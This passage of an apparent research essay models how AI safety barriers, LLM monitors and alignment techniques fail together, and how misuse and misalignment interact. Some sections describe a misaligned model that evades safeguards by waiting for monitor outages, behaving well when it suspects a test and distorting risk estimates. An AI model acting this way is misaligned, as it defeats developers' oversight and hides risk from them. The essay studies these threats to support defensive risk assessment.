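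They also measured how much voting improved results. A single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, and a vote among five did so 91% of the time, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Developers who want varied safeguards probably won't get them by giving one model several sets of instructions.

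### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models' errors also overlap outside code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after controlling for which company built them.

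Nogueira and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. The failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two results can both be right, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same test. Joint failure is the more relevant measure for barriers, because if both let a harmful action through, it doesn't matter whether they failed for the same reason.

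When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

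k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that difficult items cause the overlap. But in Kohli's analysis, how much human annotators disagreed about each item explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. The models may share flaws unrelated to difficulty. Or the items that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, which would make human disagreement a poor measure of difficulty for models.

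Pairwise correlations are also not enough to predict how often larger groups of models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studies 67 models and notes that no method of choosing among models can succeed on a question they all get wrong. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, estimates of the rate of such questions based on pairwise correlations were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. The multiple Greek letter model needs γ as well as β for a similar reason.

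*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether pairing models from different developers reduces shared errors. It used 15 models that judged whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the proportion of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. This is because joint error also depends on how often each model is wrong, which varied much more from pair to pair than the correlation did. A developer choosing a second monitor therefore seems to gain more from better accuracy than from using another company's model.

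Gorbett and colleagues also address a practical problem with measuring shared errors. If two monitors both approve a harmful action, neither raises an alarm, so the failure may never enter the developer's records. A β calculated from those records would be too low. Their partial solution is to show both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and this can be detected without knowing the right answer. The count of such cases is only a minimum, because the test can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

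### Two checks on the same action

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested real safeguards, which approve or block an AI agent's actions before they take effect, rather than using code or exam questions as stand-ins. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked. It did not include an adversary who adapted to the safeguards.

| Pair of checks | Each alone misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
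|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| A set of fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The two AI judges missed the same actions nearly five times as often as independence predicts. We can find the corresponding beta factor by setting Q to 0.105 in the beta-factor formula and looking for the β that gives a joint probability of 0.052. A β of 0.46 is about right:

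(0.54 × 0.105)² + (0.46 × 0.105) = 0.003 + 0.048 ≈ 0.052

Nearly half of each judge's misses behave as though they came from a cause that also makes the other judge miss. The industrial checklist for electronic safety systems gives a β of at most 10%, so a developer who used it for these judges would have badly underestimated the overlap.

With a β of 0.46, both barriers in the running example would fail with probability 0.049, and the illustrative chance of serious harm would be about one in 140 instead of one in 690. This is only a rough guide, because Yang measured misses on single actions, whereas each barrier in the example holds or fails for a whole year. The example's monitor and access limit also work in different ways, so they may be more like the rules and the judge, for which independence was a good approximation. But that result rests on only seven joint misses, and the true rate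 of joint misses could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

The β of 0.46 is also hard to interpret. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges to some actions being harder for every check, depending on how he measures difficulty and what he counts as a miss. If the higher figure is right, training the judges separately might not help much, and adding a check for which different actions are hard would help more. The fixed rules seem to have been such a check.

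### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Nobody has made a comparable measurement for the techniques that are meant to keep a model aligned in the first place. Dung and Mai instead used argument to judge which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven techniques. The conditions are:

- Developers can't or won't pay the safety tax.
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
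- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Something produces emergent misalignment.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
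| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust the model's internal activity | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
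| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs | 2 |

The top three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they all fail under the same five conditions. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three techniques that failed independently would provide. Every technique except Scientist AI fails under dangerous generalization, but Dung and Mai think that systems built this way will probably be much less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalization is the only condition under which both clearly fail.

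Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are debatable even on their own account. For instance, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion in their summary table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The entries also aren't enough to estimate β, because a shared condition matters little if it is very unlikely, and it may defeat one technique much more often than another.

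The list is more useful as a source of named causes for a fault tree. Emergent misalignment stands out because Dung and Mai allow that someone could produce it intentionally. On their analysis, it would defeat four of the seven techniques, including the three cheapest. A malicious person with fine-tuning access could therefore be a shared cause of failure for several defenses against misalignment.

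### The missing experiment

All of these results concern models or barriers failing together. In the event tree, they bear on the 0.02 probability that both barriers fail against a single threat. We can't use them to estimate how often misuse and misalignment occur together, or P(A | U), because two monitors could share half of their misses whether misuse made misalignment more likely, less likely or neither. We also can't use them to estimate the 0.20 probability that both barriers fail when they face both threats, because none of these researchers tested barriers against the two threats at once.

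A two-by-two experiment could directly measure the interaction between misuse and misalignment. Researchers would make two versions of one model, one with further training known to cause misalignment and one with similar but harmless training. They would give both versions the same simulated tasks in a sealed environment, randomly assigning each run a legitimate or malicious instruction. Reviewers who didn't know which version they were looking at would then count the runs in which the model did harm beyond what the instruction asked for. If they counted all harm, a model that simply obeyed a malicious instruction would count as misaligned.

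| Share of runs with unrequested harm (illustrative) | Legitimate instruction | Malicious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless training | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Misaligned training | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In this example, the malicious instruction alone adds 0.03 to the rate of harm, and the misaligned training alone adds 0.09. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 0.13. It is 0.30, so the interaction is

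0.30 − 0.10 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.17

Researchers would need to decide in advance how to define the interaction. The malicious instruction quadruples the harm from the model with harmless training but only triples the harm from the misaligned model, so if the interaction is measured as a ratio, the same results would seem to show that each threat weakens the other's effect. An additive measure is more useful for estimating risk because it gives the number of extra harmful runs.

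The experiment wouldn't have to be very large to detect an effect of this size. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.06, which is small enough to clearly detect an interaction of 0.17 but not one of 0.05.

The top row of the table alone shows whether a malicious instruction makes an ordinary model do more unrequested harm, which is one way that P(A | U) could exceed P(A | not U). Because the researchers assign the instructions at random, a shared cause such as a rushed release can't explain any difference. Repeating the experiment with barriers in place would also show whether the barriers fail more often against both threats together than against one.

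The experiment covers misuse by instruction but not by fine-tuning, and it can't show whether a misaligned model would recruit malicious people. The results would also be hard to interpret if the models detected signs of a test and behaved better because of them.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment. The closest published work seems to be by Dubiński and colleagues, who varied both the training and the instructions. In one experiment, they trained a model on insecure code while telling it in every example that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, such as one to speak bluntly and not worry about causing offense. The original model and one trained on secure code did not do so under the same instructions. The effect of the instructions therefore depended on the training, which is the kind of interaction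 the two-by-two test is meant to detect.

But only one of the test instructions was malicious, and the same sentence had been used in training. Any effect it had could therefore come from the model having been trained on it rather than from its malicious content. The instruction also openly asks for malicious behavior, so harmful answers to it would count as misuse under the rule used here.

The only hint about the remaining condition, in which a misaligned model receives a malicious request, is Rao and colleagues' earlier finding that harmful requests brought out no strong sign of misalignment in their model. If that pattern held more widely, the interaction could be small or even negative. But the finding comes from one model and may depend on superficial features of that model's training data.

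## Feedback and adversaries who adapt

The two-by-two experiment would show what one malicious instruction does to one model in one run. Outside a laboratory, misuse and misalignment could each lead to more of the other. A criminal's fine-tuning might make a model misaligned, the misaligned model might plant a backdoor in another model, and other criminals might then use the backdoor. Unlike pumps and valves, people and capable models can also change their behavior in response to safeguards.

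### Why a tree can't contain a loop

Suppose an analyst draws a fault tree in which misuse and misalignment can each start independently or result from the other. Tracing the causes of misuse then requires tracing the causes of misalignment, which include misuse, so the branch never reaches a basic event. Nuclear plants have similar loops. For example, an emergency generator may need cooling water from pumps that run on the generator's electricity.

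If the analyst models only whether each threat occurs during the year, they can cut the feedback loop. Any chain must begin with a threat that started by itself, so misuse occurs if it starts by itself, or if misalignment starts by itself and leads to it. This correctly shows whether misuse occurred, but it doesn't count repeat incidents. An event tree can include further rounds only if the analyst adds headings for each one.

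### Bayesian networks and time steps

Bayesian networks, the arrow diagrams behind the general dependency model, are more flexible. Each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of outcomes of the events with arrows leading to it. To find the probability of a particular outcome for every event together, the analyst multiplies the matching entries from all the tables.

The earlier example of rushed releases forms a small network, with one arrow from the release to misuse and another from the release to misalignment. If the analyst learns that misuse has occurred, the probability that the release was rushed rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the probability of misalignment rises from 0.06 to 0.15. If the analyst then learns that the release wasn't rushed, the probability of misalignment drops to 0.04, and the misuse no longer affects it.

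Jackson and colleagues credit Judea Pearl, who formalized these networks, with a method for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. Under this method, as before, preventing misuse wouldn't make misalignment less likely, because no arrow leads from misuse to misalignment.

But the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a cycle, because the probabilities might then not add up to 1. If we drew an arrow in each direction between misuse and misalignment, using the event tree's conditional probabilities, the rule for combining tables would give P(U | A) × P(A | U) = 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 as the probability of a year with both threats. The correct figure is 0.03. The probabilities of the four possible combinations would add up to 1.08.

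The usual solution is to copy every variable for each time step, which makes the diagram a dynamic Bayesian network. Misuse in January can then affect misalignment in February, which can affect misuse in March. The arrows run only forward in time, so they never form a loop.

This takes many more numbers than the yearly version, which needs three. Suppose each threat depends on whether each of the two threats occurred in the previous month. January needs two numbers and every later month needs eight, for a total of 90. If the analyst adds the two barriers and lets all four variables depend on all four from the month before, the total is 708. Using the same tables for every month after January cuts these totals to 10 and 68, but assumes that attackers, models and safeguards behave the same way throughout the year.

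The length of the time step also matters. A network with monthly steps misses a chain of incidents that starts and ends within a day. Adding an arrow within each month captures influence in only one direction, because an arrow back would recreate the cycle.

Jackson and colleagues say that adding time steps to a model is feasible but would greatly increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty. An analyst could instead keep a static model and replace it often, or use agent-based modeling, which simulates individual actors and their interactions. Participants in their workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep its models up to date.

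### Threats that trigger each other

For a loop, it is often simpler to count incidents than to use yes-or-no events. Suppose that four misuse incidents and one misalignment incident start by themselves each year. Each misuse incident triggers 0.3 misalignment incidents on average, and each misalignment incident triggers 0.5 misuse incidents. These figures are illustrative and separate from those in the running example. If M is the yearly total for misuse and N the total for misalignment, then

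M = 4 + 0.5N

N = 1 + 0.3M

The solution is M = 4.5/0.85 = 5.3 and N = 2.2/0.85 = 2.6. The totals build up as the analyst counts more rounds of triggering:

| Rounds of triggering counted | Misuse incidents | Misalignment incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 4.50 | 2.20 |
| Two | 5.10 | 2.35 |
| Three | 5.18 | 2.53 |
| All | 5.29 | 2.59 |

An analyst who ignored triggering would miss 37% of all incidents, and one who counted only one round of it would miss 15%. If a triggered incident takes about a year to happen, the rows can also represent successive years. Incidents would then keep rising for several years even if attackers and models didn't change.

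Each misuse incident leads, on average, to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 new ones after one full trip around the loop. If the product of the two triggering rates is below 1, the final totals are the one-round totals divided by 1 minus that product. If the product is 1 or more, each incident leads on average to at least one more of the same kind, and the totals grow without limit. One rate can be above 1 without causing this if the other is low enough.

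Near the limit, small changes have large effects. If each misuse incident triggered 1.5 misalignment incidents, the product would be 0.75 and misuse would settle at 18 incidents a year. At 1.8, the product would be 0.9 and misuse would settle at 45. In practice, growth would eventually stop because the supply of willing attackers would run out or the developer would withdraw the model, though it couldn't withdraw a stolen copy.

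The loop also makes prevention more valuable. With the original rates, preventing one misuse incident that would have started by itself prevents about 1.5 incidents in total, and preventing one such misalignment incident prevents about 1.8. The model's starting rates cover only incidents that started by themselves, so an analyst has to separate these from the triggered incidents in the records. Entering the recorded totals of 5.3 and 2.6 as starting rates would count the triggered incidents twice and give totals of 7.8 and 4.9.

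Nobody has measured either triggering rate. The rate at which misalignment triggers misuse is more doubtful, since AISI reported no case of a model seeking out a malicious person. If that rate is zero, the product of the two rates is zero, and runaway growth is impossible however often misuse makes models misaligned.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

The triggering model still treats attackers as if they acted at random. There was a long argument about whether analysts should model terrorists this way. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment of biological attacks, using a 17-stage event tree and methods from nuclear safety. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including the terrorists' choices, such as what to attack.

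A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in 2008 in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The committee's main objection was that the analysis took the probabilities of an adversary's choices as inputs when it should have calculated them. If scientists discovered that one biological agent was much deadlier than they thought, the event tree would still give the same probability that terrorists would choose it. The committee preferred decision trees, in which an attacker or defender can pick a branch to achieve a goal.

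*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, uses the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an analogy. Before the attacks, experts using event trees would have assigned a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airplanes as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk seem insignificant, but the terrorists chose both for a reason. The analogy is a little unfair to event trees, because many unlikely paths can add up to a large total risk. It works better as a criticism of the individual probabilities, since an expert who had thought about what the terrorists wanted might have given this path a much higher probability.

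Parnell and colleagues describe three alternatives. The first is a decision tree that treats both sides' choices as decisions and everything else as chance. In the second, the defender invests in visible protection, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investment has made available. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and treats the consequences as random. All three calculate what the attacker would do to achieve its goals.

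In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities by arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural hazards. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk, and calculated them by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it does.

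Brown and Cox (2011), the first of whom had served on the committee, replied with invented counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the ranking and tries whatever the defender considers most likely to succeed, even a random ranking comes true.

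Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Suppose both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its death toll by 900,000, or lightly against both, cutting the death toll of either by 800,000. If the attacker has to choose now, it will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

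But suppose the attacker can find out whether B would work. It then uses B with probability 0.6 and otherwise uses A. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in both cases, but the best decision depends on what the attacker can learn.

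Historical records can be misleading for the same reason. Brown and Cox give these invented success rates:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All combined | 46% | 11% |

Attack B is easier for both groups, but it looks harder overall because elite attackers nearly always used A. A defender who saw only the bottom row would strengthen defenses against A, which could push elite attackers toward B and nearly double their success rate. An AI developer that recorded misuse attempts by method but not by user skill could make the same mistake.

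Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the terrorists have. They recommend listing the probabilities consistent with different things the attacker might know, then choosing the defense whose worst expected loss is smallest. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender should concentrate resources where they do the most good when facing chance events, but spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an adversary.

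Deliberate acts can still have probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that a computer's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, even if the attacker has planned it carefully, so a probability can express the strength of the owner's belief. They compare this with software failures, which can have probabilities because nobody knows which inputs will come next. An old claim held that they can't, because a faulty program always fails on the same input.

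Ezell and colleagues therefore seem right that an analyst can assign a probability to an adversary's action, and Brown and Cox seem right that the analyst can't assume that probability stays the same when the defenses change. In the running example, a P(U) of 0.10 could reasonably summarize the risk under today's safeguards. But the earlier comparisons of safety measures kept P(U) fixed while the barriers improved. They would understate the improvement if stronger barriers deterred some malicious users, and overstate it if stronger barriers pushed others toward a method the barriers don't cover.

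### Two adversaries who can wait

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who checks conditions every day and attacks only when the chance of success is high enough. A more patient attacker has a higher success rate, even though the defenses are the same.

To apply this to the running example, suppose that each barrier is down for 10% of the year and that β is 0.2. Both are then down at the same time for 2.6% of the year, or about nine days. The danger depends on what the adversary can observe:

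| What the adversary can tell (illustrative) | Chance that both barriers are down when it acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.026 |
| Whether the monitor is down | 0.26 |
| Whether both barriers are down | 1 |

The adversary in misuse is the user, but in misalignment it may be the model. Jackson and colleagues note that in scenarios where people lose control of AI, the system may deliberately evade safeguards. A misaligned model could benefit from waiting without knowing the developer's whole system, as long as it behaved well whenever it suspected that someone was watching.

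Such a model would also make the developer's estimate of P(A) unreliable. Tests would show a low rate of misalignment because the model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. The ranking of attacks failed for a similar reason, because the attacker knew about it. Some recent models already suspect tests more often than older ones, though it is unclear whether any of them is deliberately waiting.

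Two patient adversaries could also end up acting together without any contact. A malicious user and a misaligned model that each acted on a random day of the year would pick the same day with probability 1/365, but they would always pick the same day if each waited for the first day the monitor was down. The outage would then be a shared cause of both threats as well as a failed barrier. The earlier event trees can't represent this, because they put the threats before the barriers and leave out any effect of the barriers on a threat's timing.

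Game theory is harder to apply to the model than to the user because the model's goals are unknown. However, the developer can run the same model thousands of times and examine its internal activity, which no government can do with terrorists. This advantage is smaller if the model can recognize a test.

### A hundred attempts

An adversary that can't tell when the barriers are down can simply keep trying. If both barriers fail with probability 0.01 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

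1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

To keep the chance of success over 100 attempts at 1%, the developer would have to lower the joint failure probability to about 0.0001 per attempt.

In the running example, barriers that hold stop every attempt that year, so 100 attempts are no more dangerous than one. Real barriers probably fall between this case and one where each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If half of the 1% probability of success came from a lasting flaw and half from chance on each attempt, 100 attempts would succeed with probability 0.40. Dependence between attempts therefore helps the developer, unlike positive dependence between barriers, which helps the adversary. A developer that tests its barriers should record whether the same action gets through every time or only occasionally.

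Detecting failed attempts also makes a large difference. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of leading the developer to detect and permanently stop the adversary. The adversary then gets about five attempts on average, and its chance of ever succeeding drops from 0.63 to about 0.05. If the chance of being stopped after each failure is 5%, the adversary's chance of success is 0.17. Suspending an account may not stop a person who can open another, and the developer can't stop a stolen model. An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of stopping the adversary separately for each kind of adversary.

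Errors in modeling repeated events can be very large. The Department of Homeland Security's assessment included terrorists who keep attacking after a first success until someone stops them. If they get away with each further attack with probability 0.9, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The National Academies committee found that the assessment's formula would give 1.25, and that a corrected version from the same contractor would give 91.

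The committee also doubted that even the right formula would be realistic, because any attack would lead the government to change its defenses, which would change every probability in the tree. Probabilities also change after a first AI incident. The developer may repair the weakness, but others may copy the attack until it does. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what follows, because intruders may exploit a newly discovered weakness heavily until someone fixes it.

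### Adversaries who look for shared weaknesses

An adversary can repeat an attack, but it can also search for one weakness that defeats several barriers. The beta factor therefore depends on how hard the adversary searches.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers that help computers find internet addresses, where the protection from having many servers depends on the threat. Accidents at the sites are close to independent, so the chance that accidents disable all 13 is negligible. Physically attacking every site would take about 13 times as much effort as attacking one, and guessing 13 good passwords would take about 13 times as much effort as guessing one. But if all the servers had the same defect, an attacker who had used it to enter one could enter the other 12 with hardly any extra effort.

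Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two barriers fails from its own causes with probability 0.09, and that an accidental shared cause disables both with probability 0.01. Suppose also that an adversary searching for a shared weakness has a 5% chance of finding one each week.

| Weeks of searching | β | Both barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
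| 13 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The barriers are the same in every row. A developer that estimated β from accidental failures would get 0.10, which is correct for accidents but far too low for a determined adversary. If the barriers had less in common, and the weekly chance of finding a shared weakness were 1%, the probability that both fail within 13 weeks would be 0.14 instead of 0.50. Making barriers more diverse may therefore help much more against adversaries than a developer would estimate from accident records.

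Adversaries also choose which attacks to use. In the earlier example, two barriers each missed 55% of the actions that were hard to recognize and 5% of the rest, and 3.25% of all actions got past both. An adversary that learned to use only hard-to-recognize actions would get 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of them past both barriers.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Suppose the developer replaces one of the barriers with one that has the opposite weakness, missing 5% of the hard actions and 55% of the rest. Now 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.75%, of each kind of action gets past both barriers, so the adversary gains nothing by switching from one kind to the other.

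But on the original mix of actions, the replacement by itself misses 50%, compared with 10% for the barrier it replaces. A developer that ranked barriers by average performance would reject the replacement. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise measuring how well each defense detects each type of attack, since an average holds only while attackers keep to the same mix.

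## How current AI risk assessments treat dependence

Several groups have begun to quantify AI risks, using methods that already represent some kinds of dependence. They do this best for the steps of a single cyberattack, and have done much less to model how misuse and misalignment could affect each other.

### The steps of a single attack

The most detailed estimates come from researchers led by SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attempt.

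Current risk assessments of AI-assisted cyberattacks break each attempt into steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and stealing data. The attacker has to succeed at every step, as with an AND gate. Multiplying the steps' average success rates would assume that the steps are independent, which is unlikely when one AI model helps with all of them. For example, Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on a workshop of 22 experts, say that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

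Murray and colleagues address part of this problem by making their estimates conditional on how well the AI does on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They use Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. For each step, experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed with an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty, assuming the previous step succeeded.

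To see why this helps, suppose attackers are equally likely to have a weak or a strong AI model. They succeed at each of two steps with probability 0.2 using the weak model and 0.6 using the strong one. (These figures and those in the later examples are illustrative.) The average for each step is 0.4, and multiplying the averages gives 0.16 as the probability of succeeding at both. Multiplying separately for each model gives 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The second answer is correct if the AI is the only thing that links the steps. The benchmark score is the shared factor here, as the kind of year was in the example of rushed releases.

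The score accounts only for correlation that comes from the AI's ability. The steps may also depend on the attacker's skill or the target's defenses. The SaferAI models reduce this dependence by fixing the type of attacker and target. For example, one model covers only ransomware attacks on small companies by a certain class of criminal. Some dependence remains because the models treat each step as either a success or a failure, so the estimate for the next step can't reflect whether the attacker broke in quietly or left traces. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend modeling such partial successes in future.

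The published results fix the scores on both benchmarks, either at the level of the best models of late 2025 or at the level of a model that can solve the hardest tasks. A later analyst who was unsure of both scores and treated them as independent would again leave out the correlation. In the example, with one benchmark for each step, the answer would go back to 0.16.

A benchmark that is a poor guide to a step also accounts for less of the correlation. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can deceive people, although several of the nine attacks depend on deception. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modelers calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and says the team is adding other kinds of evidence.

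Murray and colleagues run their models with one expert's estimates at a time and combine the results afterward. This also avoids the independence assumption that Baum and colleagues made when they averaged Bostrom's and Goertzel's estimates. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, all the estimates in that run are pessimistic, and the combined results still include the extremes.

### What the models still multiply

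Other parts of the SaferAI models do assume independence. In the paper on their general method, Murray and colleagues say they don't model the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although they expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work.

Suppose an attack is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, 100 people each try it once and 1% succeed, for one success. If it is easy, 300 people each try it once and 5% succeed, for 15. The average is eight successes. An analyst who multiplied the average number of attackers, 200, by the average success rate, 3%, would expect only six.

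The models also assume that alternative ways of completing a step succeed independently, which can cause an error in the opposite direction. Attackers often have more than one option, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If well-run companies tend to resist both and careless ones neither, the chance that at least one works is lower than the models imply. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

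If the analyst can name a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, the method allows it to be modeled as a separate event that influences several steps. For causes that nobody can name, Murray and colleagues mention copulas, functions that link marginal probabilities without changing them, but left them out to keep the cyber models simple. In a nuclear risk assessment, the equivalent would be to put the known shared causes in the fault tree and set the beta factor for all the others to zero.

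Other AI risk models share this problem with SaferAI's. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and say that this assumption is "rarely justified".

### Where misuse and misalignment could meet

All nine SaferAI models start with a human attacker and treat AI as a tool that makes the attacker faster or more capable. They also assume the attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards. In the running example, this means the models cover U but leave out A and the developer's barriers.

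Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets this access. Using the same probability for every attacker would add a new assumption that access is independent of attack skill, but the people best able to get past safeguards are probably also the best able to complete an attack.

Leaving out misalignment was more reasonable when people carried out most of each attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly this changed. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month, while still closely directing it. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Neither case is evidence of misalignment, but the more steps an attacker delegates,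 the more chances a model has to do harm that the attacker didn't ask for. An analyst using the SaferAI models could include this harm only by raising the figure for damage per attack, which would hide its cause.

The SaferAI team's idea of chaining models together might help. One of their nine models covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and another covers ransomware gangs, who may be the buyers. Murray and colleagues suggest using the output of the first as an input to the second. An analyst could similarly connect a model of misuse to a model of what a misaligned AI does next. Both models would have to describe the same copy of the AI, with the same capabilities and safeguards. Otherwise the analyst would reintroduce the independence assumption where the models join.

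The framework from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment covers a wider range of harms. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace how an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to societal harm. According to the workshop paper, assessors also consider how these features interact. They could therefore include a case where a criminal's request leads a model to do something worse than the criminal wanted, but only if they thought of it themselves. The framework's formula for likelihood goes from a capability to its misuse and then to harm, with no term for misalignment.

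Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood in wide bands because they don't think precise probabilities are credible for events with little or no history. Wide bands can hide an interaction. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten. For serious harm in the running example, the fully independent estimate was 0.00145 and the event tree gave 0.0083. Both are in the band from 0.001 to 0.01, so an assessor who ignored the interaction would still choose the right band. For harm from both threats together, the two estimates were 0.00005 and 0.0060, which are two bands apart. An assessor using bands is therefore much more likely to notice the interaction if the combined scenario has its own rating.

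The threshold proposal by Jackson and colleagues uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as its case study. One variable is the growth in phishing attacks, which might depend on how easily attackers can get AI tools and how well current methods detect phishing. Since there is little data, they would start with experts' estimates, count each as a certain number of observations, and update it as real data came in. Nuclear engineers do much the same for components that rarely fail.

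Misalignment could be another variable in such a network. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the technique could help with other risks, including deception by AI. They leave open whether to build one large network or several smaller ones, perhaps one for each type of threshold, but in the near term they expect fairly small networks that answer narrow questions.

Whether analysts model misuse and misalignment in one network or in separate ones affects what they can learn from an incident. In the earlier example of rushed releases, learning that misuse had occurred raised the probability of misalignment from 0.06 to 0.15. With separate networks, that probability would stay at 0.06 unless someone remembered to update it. Separate networks are easier to build and check, but someone has to keep track of the variables they share.

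### When the tests are a shared cause

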